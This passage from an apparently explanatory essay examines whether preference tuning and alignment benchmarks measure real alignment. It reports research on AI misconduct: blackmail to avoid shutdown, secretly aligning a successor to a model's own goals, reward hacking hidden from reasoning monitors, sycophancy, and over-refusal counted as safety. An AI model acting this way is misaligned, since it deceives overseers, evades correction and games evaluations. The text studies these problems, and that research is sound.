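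The test described a scenario and offered two actions, one of them misaligned, such as secretly making a successor model loyal to the current model's own goals. The ordinary model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, and the model trained on the extra documents chose it 9% of the time. The researchers had generated those documents from the same questions, more than 2,800 per question, so this result alone could reflect practice on the test. But on 1,503 other questions for which they generated no documents, the rate of misaligned choices fell from 40% to 6%. Average performance on seven capability benchmarks dropped by at most four percentage points.

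Such a result is a fairly pure case of a change in what a model chooses. Better mathematics or recall can't explain it, because neither improved. The model also didn't have to produce anything difficult, because both options were given to it.

It is less clear that the ordinary model was misaligned to begin with. It chose the misaligned option 45% of the time, not far below the 50% expected from random guessing. It may often have failed to work out which action people would want from an AI assistant. If so, condition (b) of the Codex criterion is in doubt, and the documents supplied missing knowledge. The content of the training text did affect the scores, however. Removing most discussion of AI from the pretraining data lowered the misaligned rate on the first set of questions to 31%, and adding documents about AI systems behaving badly raised it to 51%.

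Tice and colleagues then gave every model the same SFT, followed by preference tuning with DPO on 270,000 pairs. After this identical tuning, and with a system prompt asking for helpful, harmless and honest behaviour, the model trained on the good examples chose misaligned actions 9% of the time, against 34% for the ordinary model. In some settings, the tuning slightly raised the first model's rate. Tice and colleagues suggest this happened because the documents dealt with deception and power-seeking, while the safety data in post-training dealt mostly with dangerous or toxic requests.

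### Do the gains carry over to new situations?

Users make many kinds of requests besides "write three paragraphs", so a model that has learned to follow instructions should also improve on kinds that its training did not cover. If it improves only on the trained kinds, the gain looks more like familiarity with a type of task.

IFEval uses 25 types of constraint, and developers can generate as many training examples of them as they like. In 2025, Valentina Pyatkin and colleagues released IFBench, a benchmark of 58 new constraints that a program can check. They found that most models had overfitted to the familiar constraints and did not generalise well to the new ones. RLVR on a broader range of constraints improved generalisation, but RLVR is not preference tuning. Tülu's nine-point gain on IFEval after DPO can't by itself show how the model would handle an unfamiliar constraint.

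Anthropic found a related problem in behaviour that mattered more than paragraph counts. Its tests put a model in charge of a task and give it a chance to pursue its goal unethically, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traces the Claude 4 models' failures on these tests to gaps in their safety training. At the time, most of that training was RLHF on conversations without tool use. It had worked well enough for chatbots, but the resulting behaviour did not carry over to a model acting on its own with access to email.

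The experiments mostly used SFT. Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples much like the tests, in which the assistant always declined to misbehave. This only lowered the rate of misbehaviour from 22% to 15%. Choosing examples with the preference model from their RLHF pipeline worked even worse, apparently because that model's scores were a poor measure of conduct in such situations.

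Better reasoning in the examples greatly reduced misbehaviour. The researchers added instructions that encouraged the assistant to weigh its ethical obligations as it wrote the responses, then removed those instructions before training. The misbehaviour rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with a larger dataset of 85 million tokens. A dataset of just 3 million tokens, in which users described their own ethical dilemmas and the assistant gave advice, achieved the same improvement even though it was quite unlike the test.

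The two approaches did equally well on the tests, but the model trained on advice did best on a separate automated audit for a wide range of misbehaviour. Training on test-like cases had not reduced misalignment on held-out measures. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model whose training included such cases, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training close to a test is risky because it removes the evidence of a problem but leaves much of the problem in place.

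Whether good behaviour carries over can also depend on training that came before the tuning. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents about the principles they were meant to follow, then gave them identical alignment training. Two such models could generalise to different values, depending on the documents. The tuning examples were evidently compatible with more than one set of values, and the earlier training influenced which set the model learned. Neither stage was preference tuning, but preference pairs are ambiguous in a similar way, because a choice between two responses rarely reveals the reason for it.

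Another test is whether the gains last through later training. Kutasov and colleagues found that the improvements from training on documents about Claude's principles lasted through reinforcement learning in environments aimed at harmlessness. Reinforcement learning for other purposes, such as coding, might erode them more. Anthropic says it did not test whether the gains from alignment training devised by AI agents would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

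A measure can even improve because unwanted behaviour has become harder to see. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a training run that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. The run was small and not part of any production model, and the quoted passage does not describe it as preference tuning. Words associated with reward hacking, which means taking shortcuts to earn reward, became 61% less frequent during training, but the solutions showed 26% more signs of it. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% at the end.

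If the 26% increase means that 100 shortcuts became 126, the number the model did not mention rose from 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. A count of suspicious words would have shown a large improvement while the behaviour got worse. In a comparable run that kept the reasoning out of view, the model went on mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the change. A preference judge creates a similar risk because it can reject a response only for faults it notices, so a model can win comparisons by either avoiding faults or hiding them.

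### When people prefer what they did not want

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Someone who asks whether an essay is good, or states a mistaken belief about a medicine, usually wants an honest reply but may still rate praise or agreement higher. Preference tuning learns from these ratings, so it can reward something other than what the user originally wanted.

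A slight preference among judges is enough to create a strong habit in the model. Suppose judges choose an agreeable wrong answer over a polite correction 60% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward gap between the two answers is log(0.6/0.4). With β at 0.1, Kim and colleagues' default, ideal tuning multiplies the odds of the agreeable answer by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. A model that agreed with the mistake 20% of the time before tuning would agree about 94% of the time afterwards. Real training stops short of the ideal solution but shifts the model in the same direction.

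Bharadwaj and colleagues found that judge models favour flattering answers far more than people do, so human judges may not be the main source of this bias. Developers who replace people with judge models to save money could therefore be adding a preference that their users don't share.

OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering and agreeable. The company attributed this to a combination of changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Before the release, the update had done well on standard evaluations, and users in a trial seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it on the strength of the evaluation and trial results.

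The buggy-code experiment suggests a way to detect sycophancy. An evaluator asks a factual question neutrally, then asks it again with the user's mistaken opinion attached. If the model answers correctly the first time but agrees with the mistake the second time, it was able to give the right answer and didn't. Benchmarks such as MMLU and TruthfulQA include only the neutral version, so preference tuning could raise scores on both while making the model less honest with users who state an opinion.

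This check works only where the evaluator knows the right answer. Chen, Tworek and colleagues warned in 2021 that a very capable but misaligned model trained on user approval might write code that looks good even on careful inspection but does something harmful. Preference scores would rise then too, because users could not see what was wrong.

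## Do alignment benchmarks measure anything apart from capability?

An alignment benchmark may reward general capability as well as alignment. Voters on Chatbot Arena like correct and well-informed answers, so a more capable model should win more votes even without training to follow intentions better. A developer that reports the higher rating as progress in safety is safetywashing. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, checked how closely common safety scores correlate with general capability to find out which benchmarks allow this.

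### One capability score from twelve benchmarks

Ren and colleagues started with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K, MATH and BBH. They arranged the scores in a table B with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They rescaled each column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 so that benchmarks with more spread-out scores would not count for more.

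The next step was principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model. The weights w make up the first principal component, and the sum is the model's capability score:

capability score of model i = w₁B(i, 1) + w₂B(i, 2) + … + w₁₂B(i, 12)

Models that do well on one of these benchmarks usually do well on the others, so this single score accounts for 70.8% of the variation in the table. The score was −7.56 for a Qwen model with half a billion parameters and 4.85 for the much larger Mixtral 8x22B.

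Finally, the researchers ranked the models by capability score and by score on each safety benchmark, where a higher safety score meant a safer model. They then calculated the Spearman correlation between the capability ranking and each safety ranking. The correlation is 100% if the two rankings match, −100% if one is the reverse of the other, and close to zero if they are unrelated.

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
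|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Answers to 80 multi-turn questions that a judge model rates highly | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Answers that visitors vote for | 62.1% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding unethical conduct in text-based games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
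| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to get around refusals | −31.4% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge that could help with biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, pairs of capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5%. Ren and colleagues conclude that MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena largely measure capability and training compute, and that a lab can raise its scores on them without making its models safer. By their count, around half of all safety benchmarks have this problem. They recommend that designers of new safety benchmarks report each benchmark's correlation with capability and try to keep that correlation low.

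Comparing the two alignment benchmarks with the 67.5% figure makes them look more like capability benchmarks than they are. That figure describes pairs of single benchmarks, whereas the capability score combines twelve, which cancels some of the noise in each. Since the score captures 70.8% of the variation, a typical capability benchmark correlates with it at about √0.708, or 84%. (This is slightly inflated because each benchmark is part of the score.) MT-Bench comes close to 84%, but Chatbot Arena falls well short. The sample is also small. Even if all 26 models had Arena ratings, the 95% interval for Arena's correlation with the capability score would run from about 30% to 80%.

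WMDP scores have a correlation of −87.5% with capability. A developer can't raise them by making a model more capable, so Ren and colleagues are right that the benchmark offers little scope for safetywashing. But WMDP scores still track capability at least as closely as ETHICS scores do. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) argues that safety also depends on users and circumstances, since the ability that makes a model a good chemistry tutor can help someone do harm. A benchmark's correlation with capability, high or low, doesn't show whether it accounts for users and circumstances.

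The contrast between ETHICS and the two benchmarks below it is more useful for judging preference tuning. ETHICS tests whether a model can recognise a moral consideration, while MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test record what it does. More capable models were better at recognising the right answer but no better at acting on it. Ren and colleagues suggest this distinction, but warn against relying on it without measuring each new benchmark's correlation with capability.

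### The dispute over RLHF

People in AI safety were arguing about whether RLHF was safety work well before anyone measured these correlations. RLHF helped turn awkward base models into commercial products, and critics argue that the success of ChatGPT set off a race between large companies and drew billions of dollars into making models more capable. They also doubt that RLHF teaches alignment. Judges prefer smarter answers, so training on their choices rewards competence of every kind, and many of those choices concern commercial tasks such as summarising text and completing code. Critics also worry that RLHF may hide a model's faults and give its developers false confidence.

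Defenders of RLHF, including people who worked on it early, reply that researchers have to build the simple solution before they can study how it fails. More ambitious proposals, such as having two models debate in front of a human judge, also train models on human evaluations and build on the same techniques. These defenders think RLHF had only a modest commercial effect, because imitating good dialogues would have worked nearly as well, ChatGPT succeeded largely because it was a chat assistant anyone could try, and somebody would have developed RLHF soon anyway. They also argue that holding it back might have been dangerous, because people would have underestimated what models could do and then reacted more abruptly when they found out. Some defenders also distinguish capability from "aimability", which is how easily people can direct a model towards a chosen goal.

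In Tülu 3, DPO more than doubled the SFT model's AlpacaEval 2 score, which is some evidence against the claim that imitation works nearly as well, at least for newer models. But most of this dispute is about what would have happened if researchers had worked on something else, and benchmark correlations can't settle that. They are relevant to the narrower claim that a higher preference score is progress in safety. The two sides are closer on this claim than they seem, because defenders of RLHF also deny that improving it automatically improves alignment.

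### One model before and after tuning

Ren and colleagues compared finished models with one another. A correlation across finished models doesn't show what preference tuning changed in any one of them.

| Model | Capability before | Capability after | Alignment score before | Alignment score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 30 | 20 | 30 |
| B | 40 | 40 | 35 | 45 |
| C | 50 | 50 | 50 | 60 |
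| D | 60 | 60 | 65 | 75 |
| E | 70 | 70 | 80 | 90 |

Tuning raises every alignment score by ten points and leaves capability unchanged. Capability and alignment scores have a 100% correlation both before and after tuning, and a 98% correlation across all ten versions combined. Capability accounts for nearly all the differences between the models, even though it explains none of the gain from tuning.

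A low correlation between capability and a safety score can also mislead. If the developers of the most capable models put less work into safety, the two could look unrelated across models, even though making any one model more capable would raise its safety score. A tuned model might then score higher on safety because it reasons better, despite the low correlation.

A better check measures both changes in the same model:

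excess gain = change in alignment score − b × change in capability score

where b is the rise in alignment score that usually goes with one point of capability. In the example b is 1.5. If tuning had raised model C's capability by 4 points and its alignment score by 10, we would expect 6 of those 10 points from capability alone, leaving an excess of 4. Ren and colleagues call improvement of this kind differential safety progress. The estimate is rough, because b comes from models that differ in size and pretraining, and the capability change may itself be partly format fitting.

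The two most fully measured cases of preference tuning differ on this check. Tülu 3's gain on TruthfulQA came with gains in mathematics and general knowledge, so some of it may reflect better general performance. Kim and colleagues' Llama model gained on their alignment score while its capability scores fell, so greater capability can't explain that gain, however strongly alignment and capability scores correlate across models.

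Ren and colleagues' own analysis of calibration contains the same distinction. A well-calibrated model is right 80% of the time when it claims to be 80% sure. The Brier score, for which lower is better, averages the squared gap between the model's confidence and the outcome. For a model that is right with probability p and always states confidence c, it comes to

Brier score = (p − c)² + p(1 − p)

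The first term measures calibration, and the second shrinks as accuracy rises for models that are right more than half the time. A model with 80% accuracy and a constant 95% confidence scores 0.0225 + 0.16, or about 0.18. Training it to have 80% confidence lowers the score to 0.16, an improvement due entirely to calibration. But a model with 90% accuracy and a constant 100% confidence scores 0.01 + 0.09, or 0.10, which is better than the perfectly calibrated model's score. Across chat models, Brier scores on MMLU had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy. Ren and colleagues call the Brier score highly misleading for comparing models, but grant that it may isolate calibration when researchers compare techniques on a single model.

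They are less willing to rely on that remedy for safety benchmarks. Researchers can agree to hold the model constant when they test a safety method, but such norms have been weak. Once a score becomes popular, developers will find it easier to raise it by making models more capable. That is a good reason to distrust a safety leaderboard, but it hardly applies to an experiment that started from one model and reported both kinds of score.

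### How much depends on the choice of models

Correlations across models can also change a lot when researchers add more models. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran four benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. In one of them, R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and labels each one safe or unsafe. In another, AgentHarm, the model itself receives harmful tasks and the tools to carry them out.

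Among the first seven models that Wang and colleagues tested, those that were better at recognising harmless records in R-Judge tended to do worse on AgentHarm, with a correlation of −0.64. Across all 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When they drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter of the sets gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction, so the apparent trade-off was probably an accident of which models they had tested first.

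R-Judge's main score has another weakness. It is F1, which combines precision (the share of "unsafe" labels that are right) with recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches). A program that labels everything unsafe has perfect recall, and its precision equals the share of records that really are unsafe, π. Its score is

F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

With π at 0.527, this comes to 0.690, which is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models with valid results. All five could tell safe from unsafe records to some degree. Preference tuning that made a model label every record unsafe could therefore raise its R-Judge score. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on safe and unsafe records, would give the same program 0.5.

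The choice of score also changes how much R-Judge appears to depend on capability. Balanced accuracy correlated with MMLU at 0.71, while the share of harmless records that a model recognised as harmless correlated at only 0.16. AgentHarm can reward a lack of skill more directly, because it counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe. Llama 3.1 8B had the best AgentHarm score of the 18 models, 0.89, although it recognised only 4% of the harmless records in R-Judge. It may have refused many of the harmful tasks, or tried them and failed.

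Wang and colleagues then tested models for misaligned acts in fictional scenarios where the models could blackmail someone or leak information. They measured capability by combining MMLU and GPQA scores. Among the first 21 models, capability correlated at −0.44 with avoiding such acts, so more capable models tended to behave worse. Capability correlated at +0.60 with success at ordinary customer-service tasks.

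| Models | Number | Correlation of capability with avoiding misaligned acts |
|---|---|---|
| First panel | 21 | −0.44 |
| Added models only | 19 | +0.07 |
| All models | 40 | −0.16 |

The full panel weakens the case that capability makes models more likely to misbehave, but doesn't refute it. The 95% interval for the change between the first panel and the full one runs from −0.25 to +0.78, which includes zero. The full panel also contains the models that first suggested the pattern, so it isn't an independent test.

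Comparing models from the same developer removes some of the differences between companies. Among the six developers with at least four models each, capability had an average correlation of −0.14 with avoiding misaligned acts and +0.26 with resisting jailbreaks, but the signs varied between companies. Models of similar capability from different developers had clearly different safety scores, as we would expect if training choices affected safety separately from capability. However, each developer contributed only a few models, and tests of knowledge may miss skills that matter for agents.

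### Do tests of one concept agree?

A benchmark that measures honesty should rank models much as other honesty tests do, which social scientists call convergent validity. It should also agree less with tests of other things, which is called discriminant validity. A new anxiety questionnaire would lack discriminant validity if its results correlated more strongly with reading ability than with other measures of anxiety.

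In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) applied these ideas to 56 benchmarks and 53 instruction-tuned models. They sorted the benchmarks by the concept each was meant to measure, then left out four on which the models barely differed and four that were very sensitive to output format. On those last four, their model rankings had an average correlation of only 0.25 with rankings from an earlier study that had prompted the models with worked examples, compared with 0.74 on ten other benchmarks that the two studies shared.

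Capability benchmarks for the same concept agreed well, but those for different concepts often agreed just as well, so the tests did not distinguish knowledge from reasoning. By contrast, two safety benchmarks for refusal, or two for bias, often ranked the models in unrelated or even opposite orders. Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability tests than with one another, which supports part of Ren and colleagues' critique.

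Scores on BBQ, a widely reported bias benchmark, may partly reflect reasoning ability. One question mentions that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that the passage doesn't say. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, with a difference in average correlation of 0.15 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). A tuned model that does better on BBQ may therefore have become more careful about what a passage implies, without becoming less biased.

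Refusal tests are a clearer exception to the idea that alignment benchmarks measure only capability. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so the two kinds of test evidently detect a real difference in behaviour. But a developer who reported only refusals of harmful requests could present excessive caution as safety, much as with R-Judge.

Desai and colleagues don't conclude that the safety benchmarks that disagree are badly made. "Bias" may cover several largely unrelated behaviours, and good tests of each would then disagree. Their method can't remove the influence of general ability, which may raise many scores together whatever the benchmarks measure.

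### The effect of the answer format

Part of the agreement between benchmarks comes from how researchers score them. Desai and colleagues studied benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, and regressed the correlation between each pair on whether the two shared a concept and whether they shared a format. The formats were multiple choice, free answers matched against a key by a program, and free answers judged by a language model. The coefficient was 0.275 for a shared format and 0.138 for a shared concept. When they grouped the formats into only two categories, judged by a model or not, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the one for concept fell to about zero. But most of the refusal tests relied on judge models, so the data don't cleanly separate format from concept.

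*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) came closer to doing so by giving five models the same 220 items both as multiple choice and as open questions.

| Benchmark | Multiple choice | Open question | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (share not sycophantic) | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| MMLU | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

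When the questions were open-ended instead of multiple-choice, the models' three safety scores rose and their score on MMLU, the capability test, fell. But a program scored the multiple-choice answers and a judge model scored the open-ended ones, so the change in scoring may have contributed to these differences. The results don't show that the models were safer when they answered freely, although flattery may be easier to avoid when the flattering answer isn't listed as an option.

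The effect of question format on sycophancy scores also varied between models. GPT-5.2 scored 57.1% on multiple choice and 60.0% on open questions, while Claude Opus 4.6 went from 42.1% to 75.0%. GPT-5.2 therefore led by 15 points on multiple choice and trailed by 15 points on open questions. If preference tuning changes how a model responds to a list of options, its measured effect on sycophancy could also depend heavily on the format.

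### A general alignment factor

*Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) seems to contradict Desai and colleagues. Petrova and Burden put 24 models through 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours, such as admitting uncertainty, protecting privacy and accepting correction. In one scenario, a user claims experience at a start-up accelerator to pressure the model into dropping a sound criticism of a business plan. Models that did well on one behaviour usually did well on the rest. Petrova and Burden calculated principal components much as Ren and colleagues did, but from alignment scores. The first component captured 60.2% of the variation, and the second only 7.8%. Only self-preservation was negatively related to the general factor, and the relationship was weak.

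The two studies can both be right, because they held different things constant. Desai and colleagues combined benchmarks by many different teams, with different definitions and scoring. Petrova and Burden used one set of procedures to build the scenarios, one scale from 1 to 5 and one main judge, Claude Opus 4.5. Desai and colleagues estimate that a shared judge-model format is enough to make benchmarks agree much more. Petrova and Burden's top mark also required an answer to be helpful as well as appropriate, which would favour capable models on all 37 behaviours. Petrova and Burden also note that developers may train for many of these behaviours together, so the scores would rise together even if the behaviours have no common source.

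Some of their evidence suggests that the factor reflects more than the judge's taste. On 50 scenarios, the judge's scores correlated at 0.84 with the average scores of human raters. But the judge and the raters agreed far less about why an answer deserved its score, especially about which specific faults it contained, so both could have been responding to a general impression of quality. Scoring the same scenarios in a second format, with each judge rating only one behaviour, would show how much of the general factor remains.

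Petrova and Burden also checked whether their factor was just measuring capability. Across the 19 models with a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many capability benchmarks, the factor's correlation with the index was 0.72. This means the two share 52% of their variation, and Petrova and Burden describe the rest as unexplained by capability. With so few models, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about 0.4 to 0.9, so the shared variation could be anywhere from about 16% to 80%. The unexplained part also includes errors in both measures, so it may not all be alignment. The shared part doesn't necessarily mean that capability produces good behaviour, since the best-funded laboratories may do more work on both. Petrova and Burden did not compare training methods, so their results don't show whether preference tuning would change a model's score on the whole factor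 or only the behaviours that its data covered.

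## How can one study separate the three explanations?

To find out why tuning raised a model's score, researchers need to compare versions of the model that differ in one respect at a time. They also need more than one kind of measurement. A second answer extractor can reveal format fitting but not latent skill, and repeated sampling can reveal latent skill but not whether a model does what people ask.

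A small laboratory could afford such a study because Tülu's SFT model is public and pairing responses from small Qwen models avoids the main expense of preference data. Geng and colleagues estimate that GPT-4o's ratings for Tülu's original pairs cost about $10,000, and that generating the Qwen responses took about 6% of the computation needed for the original responses.

### Five versions of one model

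**The untuned model with its best prompt** is the SFT model, given clear instructions and a few worked examples. Researchers should choose the prompt on separate questions, because choosing it on the test itself favors prompts that scored well by luck. If 16 prompts were equally good and each score had an independent error of 1.5 points, the highest score would be more than 2.5 points too high on average.

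Researchers could train one version of the model on answer format only. For DPO, they could build pairs in which both responses have the same reasoning and the same final answer, right or wrong, and only the preferred one puts that answer where the extractor looks. Earlier experiments of this kind used reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) describes a model rewarded whenever a program could find a final answer, correct or not. The model improved by about 29% on MATH-500 and 11% on average, though less than under a reward for correct answers. In *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025), a format reward matched a correctness reward for the first 15 training steps, then produced almost no further improvement even after 100. Comparing the two only at step 15 would have suggested that correctness didn't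 matter, so researchers should compare the versions at several points in training.

**The preference-tuned model.** This is the version whose gain needs explaining.

One can train two controls, one on reversed preference pairs and one on pairs of equal quality, with the same prompts and number of steps as the main run. If the controls improve as much as the main run, the preferences can't be the cause. Geng and colleagues found that reversing the pairs made Llama slightly worse, but they tried equal pairs only in their experiment with bold headings. For mathematics, an equal pair could be two correct solutions or two incorrect ones.

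Training each of the four tuned versions three times, with different random seeds, would take twelve runs.

### Four measurements

Researchers should choose the second grader before they see results. When Lyu applied different public extractors to identical outputs, the largest and smallest gains for the same models, benchmark and prompt differed by a median of 15 points. Lyu's fixed extractor counts a missing answer as wrong, because ignoring missing answers could inflate accuracy if they were mostly on hard questions. The main analysis excludes comparisons in which the extractor finds answers in fewer than half of either model's outputs, or in which the two models' extraction rates differ by more than 20 points.

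The effect can be large even within mathematics. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on GSM8K raised MATH-500 accuracy by 13 points under strict grading but by only 3 under lenient grading. A fixed extractor also helps to interpret the format-only version, which should then score about the same as the untuned model. If it scores higher, its training probably elicited some skill, even though the training contained no information about correct answers.

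Sampling the untuned model many times per problem and measuring pass@k shows whether it could already reach the right answers. This works best where a program can check the answers against a key.

Equal task training, or train-before-test, removes differences in familiarity with the task. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, describe a version that needs only one labelled question. Reinforcement learning first trains the model on that question, then on the benchmark's other questions without an answer key, rewarding answers that agree with the majority of the model's own attempts. This training almost closed the average 27-point lead that other teams' tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B had over the base model, although a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 stayed ahead.

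The results of the usual alternative, SFT on a separate training set, depend heavily on which set the researchers choose. Wang and Heckel tried four sets, and the same small model's MATH-500 accuracy varied by more than 16%. With their method, it varied by less than 1% when they changed the labelled question. But their method rewards majority answers, which can elicit skill as well as teach the task's form.

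To measure intent-following, researchers could write items in pairs that use the same material but ask for different things. For example, one item might ask for a full solution to an equation, and the other for a hint that leaves the solution out. If a is the share of full solutions when the user asks for one, and b is the share when the user asks for a hint, then

responsiveness = a − b

If tuning raises a from 70% to 90% and b from 40% to 60%, responsiveness (a minus b) stays at 30 points. If b instead falls to 20%, responsiveness rises to 70 points. The researchers must first check that the untuned model can write both kinds of response, since otherwise a gain might reflect a new ability. They should then measure responsiveness on fresh samples, because the model will have passed the first check on some items by luck.

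| Comparison | Explanation it tests | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned and untuned models under two graders | Format fitting | Both graders show the same gain |
| Format-only and preference-tuned versions under the original grader | Format fitting | The format-only version gains little |
| Tuned model and the untuned model with its best prompt, under the fixed grader | Elicitation | The untuned model stays far behind after a thorough search for prompts |
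| Tuned and untuned models with several hundred samples per problem | Elicitation | The tuned model still solves many problems that the untuned one doesn't |
| Tuned and untuned models after equal task training | Familiarity or elicitation | The gap remains |
| Tuned and untuned models on paired requests | Better intent-following | Responsiveness doesn't rise |
| Preference-tuned version and the two controls | Any effect of the preferences themselves | The controls gain as much |

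### Checking the measurements themselves

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) studies how fine-tuning changes safety-related behaviour, and several of its checks would suit this design. One is a null test, which compares two independent samples from the same model and should find no difference. Another is a known dose, a change whose size the researchers control. Kaplan trained models on medical advice and varied the share of it that was harmful. Here, researchers could take 1,000 responses, choose 100 with correct boxed answers and rewrite those answers in plain text. A grader that reads only boxed answers should score the rewritten set ten points lower, while the fixed grader's score should not change.

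When a test finds no change, Kaplan also states how large a change it could have missed. A control reported as not improving on a small benchmark might have improved by two or three points.

His results are a reason to test intent-following with reasoning both on and off. When Qwen3.5-9B reasoned before answering, versions trained on data in which up to three-quarters of the advice was harmful behaved like one trained only on correct advice. With reasoning off, their behaviour shifted steadily as the harmful share grew. A laboratory that tuned a reasoning model could therefore miss a change in responsiveness if it ran the paired items in only one mode.

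### An invented example

Suppose a laboratory tests its models on 1,000 mathematics problems. All the scores below are invented.

| Model | Original extractor | Fixed extractor |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned, plain prompt | 40% | 50% |
| Untuned, with a few demonstrations | 57% | 58% |
| Preference-tuned, plain prompt | 60% | 61% |

The reported gain is 20 points, from 40% to 60%. Under the fixed extractor, the gain is 11 points, from 50% to 61%, so 9 of the 20 points are format gain, a format share of 45%. With demonstrations, the untuned model reaches 58% under the fixed extractor, so 8 of the remaining 11 points can be gained without preference data.

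The last 3 points are unexplained. They could come from a new skill, a latent skill that the demonstrations failed to elicit, or chance, so they can't simply be counted as a gain in intent-following. Some of the 8 points may also reflect better intent-following, since people who used the plain prompt wanted correct answers too. Responsiveness on the paired items can show whether intent-following improved, but it is measured on different questions, so it can't be subtracted from the 20 points.

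Results from the other versions could change this account. For example, if the version trained on equal-quality pairs also scored 61% under the fixed extractor, the laboratory would have no reason to attribute any of the gain to the preferences.

### Why the shares are only approximate

The causes interact, so their shares depend on the order in which the laboratory removes them. If it changes the extractor first, the gap falls from 20 points to 11, and adding demonstrations then reduces it to 3. If it adds demonstrations first, the gap falls from 20 points to 3 (57% versus 60%), and changing the extractor then leaves it at 3 (58% versus 61%). The format share is therefore 45% in the first order and zero in the second.

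Both calculations are correct. The demonstrations showed the model where to put its answer as well as how to approach the problem, so they removed the format gain too. Averaging the two orders would assign 4.5 points to format and 12.5 to demonstrations but would hide this overlap, so publishing all six scores is more informative.

The laboratory should also give the demonstrations to the tuned model. If its score stays at 61%, the demonstrations and the tuning probably supply much the same thing. If it rises to 68%, the tuned model scores 10 points higher than the untuned one under the same prompt, so the tuning has added something that these demonstrations don't supply.

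A worked solution used as a demonstration may teach the model a method it lacked, in which case the 8 points do not come purely from elicitation. To check this, researchers could use demonstrations from another subject, or solutions that the untuned model wrote. If those work equally well, the model probably had the skill already. If only expert solutions to very similar problems help, it is much less certain that the model had the skill. The same question applies to training on a single demonstration.

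Sampling error may be as large as the unexplained remainder. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of a difference between two models' scores. If researchers know only the two percentages, p₁ and p₂, and the number of questions N, it is

standard error = √( p₁(1 − p₁)/N + p₂(1 − p₂)/N )

If two models score 58% and 61% on 1,000 problems, the standard error of the difference is 2.2 points when the scores are treated as independent, and the 95% interval around the 3-point difference is 4.3 points either way. Comparing the models question by question is more precise, because both face the same easy and hard problems. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) finds that the standard error of this paired comparison is usually close to √(p(1 − p)/N), where p is one model's accuracy and N is the number of problems. Here that is about 1.5 points, or 3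 points either way at 95%.

The tuned model might solve 135 problems that the prompted one misses and miss 105 that the prompted one solves. The difference is 30 problems, or 3 points, but the confidence interval runs from about zero to 6 points, so the remainder could be anything from nothing to more than half of the 11-point gain. Detecting a true 3-point difference 80% of the time would take about 2,100 problems.

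Averaging many answers to each problem can achieve some of the same precision. Wang separately measures the noise from variation in a model's answers and the noise from the choice of questions. On MATH-500, the standard error from the questions was typically less than half the standard error from the answers. If the same held here, averaging enough answers would cut the total standard error from 1.5 points to less than 0.7. Miller advises against lowering the sampling temperature instead, because that changes the model's behaviour and can make the remaining error larger.

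These calculations treat each problem as independent, but paired requests are related, so researchers should count each pair once. The calculations also leave out differences between training runs, which only the repeated runs with new seeds can measure.

### How2Everything

In *How2Everything*, Chang, Lo and colleagues (2026) ran several checks of this kind on models they trained to write practical instructions, such as how to make glazed nuts in a slow cooker. A judge model looks for any error or omission that would stop the reader from reaching the goal, and the score is the percentage of responses without one. They trained the models with reinforcement learning, using rewards from the judge and from programs that checked the numbering and length of the steps. This training used no preference pairs, but like preference tuning it relied on a judge that could be wrong.

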